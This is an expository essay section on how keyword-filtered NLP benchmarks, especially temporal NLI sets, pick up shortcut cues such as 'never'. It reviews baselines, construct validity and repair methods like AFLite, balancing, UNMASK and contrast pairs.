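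A word can also affect the sentiment of a review without predicting it on its own. For example, a set of 100 reviews might contain 25 each of "was delicious", "was disappointing", "wasn't delicious" and "wasn't disappointing". Half of the reviews with "delicious" are positive, and so are half of those with "wasn't", so the set meets the condition for a competency problem. Yet replacing "delicious" with "disappointing", or "wasn't" with "was", reverses the sentiment every time.

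People don't write equal numbers of negated and plain sentences. If only one review in ten had a negation, 100 reviews would include 45 each of "was delicious" and "was disappointing" and 5 each of the other two. "Delicious" would then be positive 90% of the time, even though no one had done anything Eisenstein would call bias. Removing every correlation requires an exact balance between negated and plain sentences, and a realistic grammar would need many more such balances. Practically every collection of ordinary text is therefore faulty by Gardner and colleagues' standard. They could reply that a test doesn't have to look like ordinary text, which is a fair answer for a test built from scratch.

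### The case of "never"

"Never" is useful for comparing the two views because it predicts contradiction in MNLI and its meaning can also decide the answer. In the invented NLI benchmark from the filtering example above, "never" has a z of 8.2, far over the threshold, so Gardner and colleagues would call it an artifact.

Eisenstein's criterion gives a different result. If the premise is "The museum opens on Sundays", then "The museum never opens on Sundays" is a contradiction, and changing "never" to "sometimes" makes it an entailment. The label isn't invariant to the word, so "never" is not like "pizza". But "The museum never charges for entry" is neutral given the same premise, so a model that predicts "contradiction" whenever "never" appears isn't handling the word's meaning correctly.

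Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe this combination with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an item with both the word and the label would lose the label if the word were replaced with another suitable one. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an item with neither would gain the label if the word were added. An irrelevant word scores low on both, while negation in NLI has high necessity and low sufficiency. Their example pairs a premise about a differential that "compounds to a hefty sum over time" with the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". A reader must know whether "not" is there to tell whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise. In an exception they give, "The woman was happy" contradicts "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" because of "angrily", and the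 "not" is irrelevant.

Joshi and colleagues argue that a model should use a word like "never", but that it is a mistake to use it without the rest of the sentence. They also note that the word is associated with contradiction both because of its meaning and because crowdworkers habitually negate the premise. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that negation is associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions, which suggests that this habit accounts for much of the skew.

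Eisenstein's criterion is too lenient to settle the matter here, because almost any word in a hypothesis can affect whether the premise entails it. Changing "sleeping" to "sitting", or "cats" to "dogs", can turn a contradiction into an entailment, so the label isn't invariant to the best-known artifacts in SNLI either. Eisenstein acknowledges part of this problem, noting that neither criterion gives a reason to worry more about negation than about an adjective.

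Datasets also differ in how often a negation matters. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) counts a negation as important if removing it changes the right answer. By this measure, 63% of the negations in SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, were unimportant, compared with 97.7% in QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Applying the same measure to "never" in a filtered NLI benchmark would show how many items test the word.

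Two recent audits used the same method and found very different kinds of cues. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of answers, including their length and number of negations. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without the questions, and 62.5% without the count of negations. But the questions are about popular misconceptions, and Namjoo and colleagues caution that the right answer to such a question is often a denial. By contrast, the cue in HaluEval QA, a test for detecting invented answers, is length, which has nothing to do with truth. Its accurate answers average 2.3 words and its invented ones 11.2.

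### When a low score is misleading

A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect a cue in the premise, as Feng and colleagues showed by replacing each premise in SNLI with the name of the label. A premise-only baseline would detect that cue, so they also built a version whose cue neither baseline can detect. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and the two together determine the label.

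| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. A model given both can learn the label for each of the nine combinations and get every item right without understanding any of the sentences.

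Real datasets contain weaker versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI's hypotheses alone and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding just the last noun of each premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to about 15% of the items the first classifier had missed. One newly solved item has the premise "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying". BERT answered "entailment" from the hypothesis alone but correctly answered "contradiction" when "camera" was added, probably because the children who look at cameras in SNLI's captions are usually smiling.

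Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the word "camera" can't contradict anything. But people do tend to smile for cameras, so the model has arguably learned something true about the world. Either way, the model didn't need to read that the boy was smiling, and a hypothesis-only baseline would have classed the item as hard.

A keyword filter that accepts a match in either sentence creates a link between the two, and a baseline that sees only one sentence at a time can't measure how much a model could gain from that link.

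### When a high score is misleading

A model trained on data with strong cues may still learn to use the whole item. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare such a model to a person learning a task from examples that make cheating possible. A person who sees only the hypotheses has to rely on the cues, but one who also sees the premises may learn to do the task properly.

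Srikanth and Rudinger trained RoBERTa on SNLI twice, once with the hypotheses alone (70% accuracy) and once with both sentences (91%). To test whether the second model relied only on the hypothesis, they took test items that either the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model had labeled correctly, so most of the items contained a usable cue. They then rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted its original premise, in which a girl walks an ox in a lush green field. In the new premise, the girl sits on an ox that is carrying her through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis. One author wrote the new premises, and the other labeled the items without seeing the intended answer.

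They edited 50 SNLI items for each possible change of label. The table shows how often the model trained on both sentences gave the new label.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

A model that ignored the premise would have repeated its old answers and got nearly all of these wrong. RoBERTa averaged about 73%, so it used the premise. A bag-of-words model given both sentences scored only 16%, so the new premises did not simply contain obvious new cues. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model trained on such data might be ignoring the context but can't prove that it is.

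Their results also show that the warning was partly justified. The model scored 18 points lower on the edited items than on ordinary ones, and it recognized only 42% of the 50 neutral hypotheses that had become entailments. That percentage is imprecise because the group is small, and some of the edited premises may have been harder to interpret than the originals. But a low score is also what one would expect if the wording typical of neutral hypotheses still made the model more likely to answer "neutral".

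Tests designed to break a shortcut can also give conflicting results. Joshi and colleagues looked at items where nearly all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise but the premise doesn't entail it. RoBERTa-large got 93.6% of these items right in MNLI and 56.2% in HANS. BERT got 82.5% and 12.9%. They point out that HANS relies on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences with "probably", so a model may fail because it never learned the construction. The MNLI scores could be too high, because about half of the exceptions to the word-overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues counted in MNLI have a negation only in the premise, and a model can get those right with another shortcut.

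Partial-input scores are also harder to interpret for current models. For *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read 180 explanations that three models had written while answering grade-school science questions from the options alone. In some, the model used a trivial cue, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, rejected false statements or guessed what the question had been. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong. A written explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although these passed several standard checks.

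A classifier like fastText can't do anything comparable, so its 67% on SNLI is easier to interpret. To interpret a large model's score, one has to look at the items. On one science question about exothermic reactions, a model that saw only the answer options picked "car engine" because the other three belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues changed the right answer to "gas stove", the model no longer found it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis similarly conclude that a score that stays high after words are removed "tells us more about the benchmark than about the model".

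### Does the answer depend on the named skill?

If someone removed every cue from TRAM's temporal NLI task, so that no classifier could beat chance without both sentences, a high score would be good evidence that a model can do NLI on sentences containing time words. It would still not show that the model can reason about time, because the time word may have nothing to do with the answer, as in the item about emergency housing.

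Eisenstein's idea of invariance has a use here that the paper doesn't discuss. It is good if a review's label doesn't depend on the word "pizza", but when the label of an item in a temporal reasoning benchmark doesn't depend on the time words, the item probably tests something other than temporal reasoning. The item about football practice, described earlier, is an example.

The two aims of a filtered benchmark therefore conflict. Items with "never" are among the most likely to give away their label, but they are also among the most likely to need the word that the filter found. Deleting them would lower the cue-only score, but it would also leave a larger proportion of items like the one about football, making the benchmark a worse test of whether models understand time.

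Psychologists call the general issue construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. For that paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. In 46.2%, the designers had selected at least some items from a larger set by fixed rules, as a keyword filter does, and about four in ten benchmarks reused data from earlier ones. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) also objects that many benchmarks don't clearly establish that success requires the ability they name.

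Reused items also have the limits of their source. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from it wouldn't predict how a model handles large numbers. SNLI is similarly limited as a test of temporal reasoning because it is built from photo captions, which seldom describe more than a moment. Searching it for time words can find the few items that need temporal reasoning but can't increase their number.

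*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) compares several accounts of validity from psychology. In one, which goes back to Samuel Messick, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to what people conclude from it. GPT-4 Turbo's 87.7% on temporal NLI supports a conclusion about temporal reasoning only if the labels are correct, the wording doesn't reveal them, the answers depend on time, and the items cover the kinds of temporal reasoning named in the conclusion. A hypothesis-only baseline tests only the assumption about wording. A high baseline score is enough to put the conclusion in doubt, but a score at chance leaves the other assumptions untested.

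It is hard to judge how well the items cover the task because the task has no clear definition. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (2026), which compares nine temporal reasoning datasets, lists the phenomena in TRAM as "Order, arithmetic, frequency, duration, NLI". The first four are about time, but NLI is a type of task that can be about anything. Wang and Zhao in effect defined temporal NLI with their word list.

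Another account of validity relies on comparing tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different tests of one ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and should be less closely tied to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). This suggests checking whether a filtered benchmark's scores follow those on other tests about time or those on the pool it was filtered from. Bean and colleagues likewise recommend comparing results on a new benchmark with results on its source dataset.

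The little evidence available suggests that filtering MNLI for time words selects fairly ordinary NLI items. The models that Williams and colleagues trained did almost as well on items with time terms as on the whole development set, though items with similar scores don't necessarily test the same skill. The model that Thukral and colleagues used did well on MNLI, but on durations it barely did better than always giving the same answer. A high score on MNLI items that contain a time word is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason about time.

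## How can a filtered benchmark be tested for shortcuts, and can they be removed?

Most checks on a keyword-filtered benchmark need only a short program, because the items in the pool already have labels. People still have to read some items to find out what the word list missed and whether the answers depend on the intended skill.

### Counts and baselines

The quickest check is to compare the share of each label in the pool and in the kept set. If one label has become more common, the majority baseline has risen, and a model has to beat the new baseline. Chance rarely explains such a change in a large set. A random sample as big as TRAM's temporal NLI task would nearly always match the pool's label shares to within 0.2 percentage points. Equal shares don't rule out shortcuts, though, because cues for different labels can cancel out.

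The next check is a classifier trained only on which listed words occur in each sentence. With TRAM's NLI list of 123 entries, each item would become 246 yes-or-no values, one per entry for the premise and one per entry for the hypothesis. If this classifier beats the majority baseline, the search terms themselves are cues. In the invented benchmark with "never" and "sometimes", it would beat the baseline by more than 8 points, compared with less than 3 in the pool.

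Partial-input baselines can test the rest of the wording for shortcuts. For NLI, one classifier uses only the hypotheses and another uses only the premises. For stories, a classifier uses only the endings. It helps to train each classifier twice, once on the kept set and once on a random sample of the pool with the same size and mix of sources. If the hypothesis-only score is higher on the kept set, the filter has strengthened the cues. If the two scores are equally high, the cues came from the pool, and a better word list won't remove them.

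The samples should be the same size because a classifier learns fewer weak cues from less data. The difference in size matters little with very large sets. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) cut SNLI's training set at random from 550,000 items to 92,000, and RoBERTa's hypothesis-only score fell only from 72.0% to 70.4%. With a few thousand items, the drop could be much larger.

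### Changing the matched word

These baselines don't show whether a word matters to the answer or whether a particular model relies on it. Researchers can test both by replacing the matched word with another that fits the sentence, having a person work out the right answer for the edited sentence, and seeing how the model answers.

| | Right answer stays the same | Right answer changes |
|---|---|---|
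| Model's answer stays the same | the item doesn't test the word | the model ignores or misreads the word |
| Model's answer changes | the model uses the word as a cue | the model responds to the word, correctly if its new answer is right |

For example, "The museum never charges for entry" is neutral if the premise is only that the museum opens on Sundays, and it stays neutral if "never" becomes "sometimes". A model that switches from "contradiction" to "neutral" after this change was using "never" as a cue. Deleting the word is a worse test because damaged sentences can bias a model toward one answer, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found.

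Terenziani (2025), in *Temporal Relation Classification*, ran such a test on six models trained to identify which of two events in a news story came first. Terenziani altered 300 items so that the right answer changed, about two thirds of them by replacing words like "after" with their opposites or adding time expressions. For example, in one sentence Leon won a marathon a few years "after" having surgery, and changing the word to "before" reverses the order. The models' F1 scores fell from 0.60–0.67 to 0.40–0.45, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones on the altered items.

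The models evidently didn't use the time words reliably, but part of the drop may come from a change in how common each answer is. "Before" is the right answer for half of the original dataset and "after" for a third. Reversing them makes "before" less common, which lowers the score of any model that favors it.

### Reading kept and rejected items

Someone also has to read a random sample of the items the filter kept and decide for each one whether the label is right and whether it depends on time. With 300 items, the estimated percentages are accurate to within about six points. If a few common words such as "just" dominate the sample, a second sample with a fixed number of items per keyword shows which keywords bring in irrelevant items.

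Reading a sample of the rejected items shows what the keyword list missed. Suppose 25% of TRAM's 282,144 temporal NLI items, or about 70,500, need reasoning about time, and readers find that 9 of 300 randomly chosen rejected items do too. The filter rejected about 700,000 items, so at that 3% rate the list would have missed around 21,000 relevant ones, and its recall would be 77%. Because this estimate rests on only 9 items, the true recall could be anywhere from about 64% to 87%. Readers could also use the missed items to find terms to add to the list, such as "waiting" or clock times.

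It's best to mix the two samples so that readers don't know which items passed the filter. Blair and Maron took the same precaution with their lawyers.

### Finding the cues a model uses

A hypothesis-only baseline shows that cues exist but not what they are, and a swap test covers only the words that the tester chose to swap. *UNMASK*, a program that Ravuru and Srivastava released in August 2026, searches for cues and then tests whether a model uses them.

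The program starts by giving a language model batches of training items without their labels. The language model suggests patterns that recur but shouldn't decide the answer, and writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any item. One line checks whether the hypothesis contains a word like "no" or "didn't". The program repairs faulty code, removes near-duplicates and tests whether each pattern is associated with a label. It runs this test on one part of the data and repeats it on another to rule out chance findings. From 5,000 MNLI items it got 625 suggestions, which it reduced to 172 distinct patterns. It kept the ten that scored best on strength, frequency and accuracy.

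To test a model, the program first looks at items where a pattern points to the wrong label. If the model gives that wrong label unusually often, GPT-4o rewrites some items that contain the pattern to remove it without changing the right answer, and a second language model checks the rewritten items. The program concludes that the tested model uses the pattern if the rewriting reliably lowers the probability that model gives to the associated label, and by more than a small minimum. In a hand check of 100 rewritten items, 94 still had the right label.

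By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The table shows six of the ten patterns. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of the label are three times as high with the pattern as without it.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average drop in probability | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 points | yes | yes |
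| hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 points | yes | yes |
| negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | yes | yes |
| "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one of the sentences | contradiction | 5.6 | 8.6 points | yes | yes |
| "and", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.4 | 6.7 points | yes | no |
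| "always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | no | no |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a model need not use even a strong association. But the average drop for that pattern was about as large as the one for negation, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm an effect. The result for RoBERTa is more convincing because it showed almost no drop for three patterns that BERT uses, including the one with "never" or "always" after a premise with "and". Two models trained on the same data can therefore use different cues.

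If several patterns occur in an item, the program usually removes them together, so the drops overstate what each contributes. It also can't find cues that can't be expressed in a line of code, such as a writing style. Because the right answer has to stay the same, the test measures dependence on particular wording. On two sets of film reviews, the program found strongly predictive words such as "worst" and "superb", but removing them lowered the label's probability by less than one point on average. The rewritten reviews had to express the same opinion in other words, and BERT could still recognize it.

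Searching for patterns seems to work better than ranking words by PMI for finding topic words. On a set of online comments, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, while *UNMASK* also found words for six of the eight identity groups that annotators had marked, such as religions and races. A benchmark designer could run *UNMASK*'s patterns on both the original pool and the examples the filter kept to see which patterns the filter made more common.

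### Balancing the words

The most direct repair is to make each word equally common under every label. For "never" in a temporal NLI benchmark, this would mean deleting most of the contradictions that contain it or writing thousands of new entailed and neutral hypotheses. VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures, balances its data by adding a second picture to each question for which the answer is different, so the question alone no longer reveals the answer.

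*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues against relying on balancing. In its toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorize the two-word phrases, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

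Balancing the phrases as well would go too far. If "very good" had to be positive half of the time and negative the other half, there would be nothing left to learn. Balancing every combination of up to n words, where n is the length of the longest text in the dataset, makes every text equally likely to have any label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes every spurious correlation and still leaves something to learn.

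They also doubt that anyone should want to find it. People rely on defaults when the context is incomplete. "Who is the president of the U.S.?" normally refers to the current president, but the answer is different if the conversation is about 2019 or a television series. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would never learn such defaults.

This argument is stronger for training data than for tests. A model doesn't have to learn anything from a test, and balancing "never" does stop a model from scoring better by using that word alone. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and help models generalize. But their "not very good" example applies to tests too. A benchmark with perfectly balanced words can still have cues in its phrases, so researchers have to rerun the hypothesis-only baseline after balancing.

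### Removing what a model finds easy

One can train a classifier and discard whatever it classifies easily, rather than list suspicious words. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) did this to build *SWAG*, a test of predicting what happens next in a video. For each item, the right ending came from the video's next caption, and a language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings. In each round, the researchers trained a set of simple classifiers on part of the data, ran them on the rest, and replaced wrong endings that the classifiers easily identified with ones they misclassified. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance.

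Guessing would score 25% on the finished test. Given only the endings, fastText scored 29.0%, which suggested that few shortcuts remained, but a stronger network scored 43.6%, and BERT, which appeared soon afterwards, scored 74.8%. With the context as well, BERT scored 86.7%. A follow-up paper, *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), found that a better filter would not have been enough. When BERT did the filtering, its accuracy on endings from SWAG's language model never fell below about 75%, because those endings were too different from human writing. With endings from the first GPT model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

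HellaSwag was made using BERT and GPT, and BERT scored 47.3% on it, while people scored 95.6%. Schwartz and Stanovsky call this approach an arms race, and by 2022 a newer model had reached 93%. HellaSwag also has cues that its filter didn't remove. Chizhov and colleagues had a language model check 10,042 of its items for grammar and spelling errors. It found errors in 24.1% of the right endings, and 68.6% of the items had at least one wrong ending with an error. Since each item has three wrong endings, one would expect about 56% even if wrong endings had errors at the same rate as right ones, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Length is a clearer cue. A small Llama model chose correctly 72% of the time when the right ending was the longest and 59% of the time otherwise.

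SWAG's method needs a large supply of replacement endings, which an NLI dataset doesn't have. AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced, only removes items, so it can work on an existing benchmark. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a large model on a small part of the data, use it to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers, and set that small part aside.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random portions of these lists, and test each on the items it hasn't seen.
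3. Give each item a score, the share of those tests in which its label was predictable.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores and start again from the second step, until few predictable items remain or the set reaches a minimum size.

Le Bras and colleagues applied this to SNLI with RoBERTa as the large model, and kept 92,000 of 550,000 training items.

| | Full SNLI | Random 92,000 | 92,000 kept by AFLite |
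|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

On MNLI, RoBERTa's score with both sentences fell from about 90% to 66.2%. By the rough calculation used earlier, a hypothesis-only score of 48.5% on the filtered SNLI means that the hypothesis still reveals the label in about 23% of items, down from 58%.

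People's scores also fell, by ten points. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove items that are easy without any shortcut. It may also leave a higher share of mislabeled items, because a wrong label is hard to predict. The result also depends on the model used for filtering. When a weaker model provided the numbers for filtering, RoBERTa still scored 78.9% on the remaining items.

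There is some evidence that the items left after filtering make better training data. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a larger filtered set of 182,000 items and tested it on the HANS items where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. On the subsequence type, it scored 46.3%, against 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 19.6% after training on a random set of the same size. Scores on several other tests differed little.

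AFLite's main drawback for a temporal benchmark is that it uses no information about the skill being tested. It would remove many contradictions with "never", including those that do test understanding of the word, and would keep an item like the one about emergency housing if its label was hard to predict.

### Pruning by named features

A filter can be more selective if it uses features that a person can name. Namjoo and colleagues built such a filter for TruthfulQA, where six surface features are enough to tell true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. They measured how well the features separate the answers using AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while the six features gave 0.715 on TruthfulQA, 0.591 on SNLI and 0.641 on MNLI. SNLI scored higher than MNLI in the hypothesis-only results but lower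 here, probably because the six features include negation and length but not words like "sleeping".

Their program, Audit-Prune, gives each pair of answers a score for how strongly it supports the overall pattern. For example, if true answers generally contain more negations, a pair whose true answer has two more negations than its false one gets a high score. The program removes the highest-scoring pair, retrains the classifier and repeats this until the AUC is at most 0.53. Then it puts back every removed pair that doesn't push the AUC over the limit. The repeated retraining matters because removing pairs in a fixed order never got the AUC below 0.58.

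The pruning left 476 of 790 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2%. When Namjoo and colleagues used AFLite to reduce the benchmark to the same size, the AUC was still 0.603. That comparison favors their own method, which targets exactly the features that the AUC measures. Fourteen language models ranked in nearly the same order on the pruned set as on the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.915, slightly lower than the average of 0.961 for random subsets.

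The researchers also had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answers have the features of true ones. They trained each of nine classifiers to recognize true answers, once on the full TruthfulQA and once on the pruned version. Five did clearly better on these pairs after training on the pruned version. One of the five, built on Llama 3.2, rose from 26.7% to 45.0%. This is still worse than guessing, so the classifier must have been using other misleading cues or some that the pruning had only weakened. On another 131 pairs, which the researchers told the language model to write naturally, the choice of training version made no clear difference for any of the nine.

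The same procedure could use the words on a filter's list as its features but, like balancing, it would delete many of the items in which "never" matters to the answer.

### Writing items that fool a model

ANLI's hypotheses were meant to be difficult from the start. Each worker saw a passage and a label and tried to write a hypothesis that a strong model would get wrong. Other people checked the successful attempts, and the project ran three rounds with increasingly strong models. Common cues do little to help a worker fool the model, since a contradiction that contains "never" is easy for a model that already associates that word with contradiction. Namjoo and colleagues' six features do predict labels less well in ANLI than in SNLI or MNLI.

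But selecting items that a model gets wrong can also reverse its cues, so that they point to wrong answers. In the *UNMASK* experiments, two versions of BERT trained further to avoid MNLI's cues scored about 23% on the first round of ANLI, ten points below guessing. The writers for that round had worked against a BERT model, and the two versions probably made some of the same errors. A low score on such a set therefore partly measures how similar a model is to the one the writers faced.

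The method could work for a temporal benchmark if the writers had to make the answer depend on time. Otherwise, they could fool the model with an obscure name or difficult arithmetic.

### Edited pairs

The TRAM task about causes and effects already has pairs of questions with the same options and opposite answers. A similar pair for NLI keeps the hypothesis and changes the premise just enough to change the label:

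| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ana left before Ben arrived. | Ana was gone when Ben arrived. | entailment |
| Ana left after Ben arrived. | Ana was gone when Ben arrived. | contradiction |

A hypothesis-only classifier gives the same answer to both items in the pair, so it gets at most one right. Researchers therefore often report consistency, the share of pairs in which a model gets both items right. A pair like this one also shows that the answer depends on time, because only the time differs between the items. People have written collections of such pairs, called contrast sets, since 2020, but writing them is slow.

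Román Jaimes used language models to make such edits more cheaply. The program took SNLI items containing the phrases most strongly tied to a label, such as "nobody is", and prompted GPT-5 mini to change each premise as little as possible so that a different label became correct. In one premise, a white dog jumping to catch a toy became a white dog swimming underwater to catch it. Two language models then judged every edit, and only the edits both accepted were kept. This gave 14,631 pairs for training and 468 for testing.

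ELECTRA, a small network trained on SNLI, got 81.6% of the new test items right but had a consistency of only 63.5%. After further training on the new pairs, its consistency rose to 81.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary SNLI items fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. Román Jaimes largely prevented that loss by mixing the new pairs with an equal number of ordinary items, reselected for each pass through the data. Consistency was again 81.0%, and accuracy on SNLI was 88.4%.

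However, the new pairs have regularities of their own. Román Jaimes had contradictions turned into entailments, entailments into contradictions, and neutral items into one or the other. No edited item is neutral, so a network that recognizes machine-edited premises can rule out that answer. "Nobody is" now occurs equally often with entailment and contradiction, which Román Jaimes describes as chance level, but never with neutral. The same process produced the training and test pairs, so some of the gain in consistency may come from learning these patterns.

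Accuracy alone would also not show how the repair works. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 49.3% on the new test set, well above the majority baseline of 41.7% and close to its maximum possible score of 50%, but its consistency was zero. A benchmark with edited pairs should therefore report consistency.

GPT-5 mini was also one of the two judges of its own edits, and the judges were instructed to assume that a premise mentions everything in the scene. That assumption is reasonable for photo captions, but not for sentences about time. "Ana left on Monday" doesn't rule out that Ben left on Tuesday.

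### Writing temporal items instead

All these repairs start from items that may have little to do with time. The alternatives are to write new items from templates, convert existing judgments about time, or generate artificial facts.

Templates let the designer decide exactly what each item tests. Thukral and colleagues used them to write questions about durations, and these questions exposed a weakness that MNLI scores had not shown.

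Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023), in *JAMP*, made a larger set of templates for Japanese. They started from problems that linguists had written to test theories of meaning, and replaced the nouns, verbs and dates with blanks. Each template has a rule for the label. In one, the premise is that someone achieved something within one period, and the hypothesis is that they achieved it within another. The label is entailment if the second period is at least as long as the first, and neutral otherwise. So "Ellen achieved her goal within six years" doesn't entail that she achieved it within five. A program filled the blanks using a dictionary of which nouns go with which verbs, and produced equal numbers of items for each label a template allows.

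While generating the items, Sugimoto and colleagues used the z-test of Gardner and colleagues to look for words associated with a label, and changed the templates and vocabulary when they found any. In the end, only one word was associated with a label. They ran the same test on the data of Vashishtha and colleagues, who had converted annotators' judgments about durations and the order of events into NLI items, and found that a substantial number of words predicted the label.

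Starting from real judgments about time makes the items relevant but doesn't remove cues. Some of these associations may reflect facts about the world. For example, few everyday events last for years, so a hypothesis in which one does is probably false regardless of the premise. The comparison also favors JAMP, because its designers had used the same test to decide what to change.

Writing test sentences automatically causes other problems. Graduate students had to discard about 40% of JAMP's test sentences, such as "Charlie sucked ink". All 100 labels in a random check were defensible, but some depended on whether a phrase like "for three hours" means exactly three hours or at least three.

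A template can be a shortcut even if no single word in it is. In the template about Ellen's goal, a model could compare the two numbers and ignore everything else. Adding a template with "at least" would expose a model that does this, because working somewhere for at least six years entails working there for at least five, even though the second number is smaller. Models learn such regularities easily. BERT, for example, learned to treat passives in the HANS templates as a sign of non-entailment. Sugimoto and colleagues therefore held some patterns back from training, and found that models handled new dates and times but failed on some new patterns, such as those about habits.

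*Test of Time*, a benchmark published in 2025, uses invented facts in one of its two parts, so a model can't answer those questions from memory. The entities have names like E1, and each fact has a start and an end date. The designers can also vary the number and order of the facts. But the items state every date explicitly, so they test date calculation more than the understanding of ordinary sentences. None of them resembles the example of the repaid loan, which depends on time but has no obvious time word.

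A keyword search is good at finding natural sentences. One could use it to collect premises about time, then have people write edited pairs in which only the timing changes. Writing pairs by hand would be too slow for a benchmark of TRAM's size, but a few hundred are enough to measure a model's consistency to within about five points. Wang and Zhao tested their chat models on only 300 NLI items.
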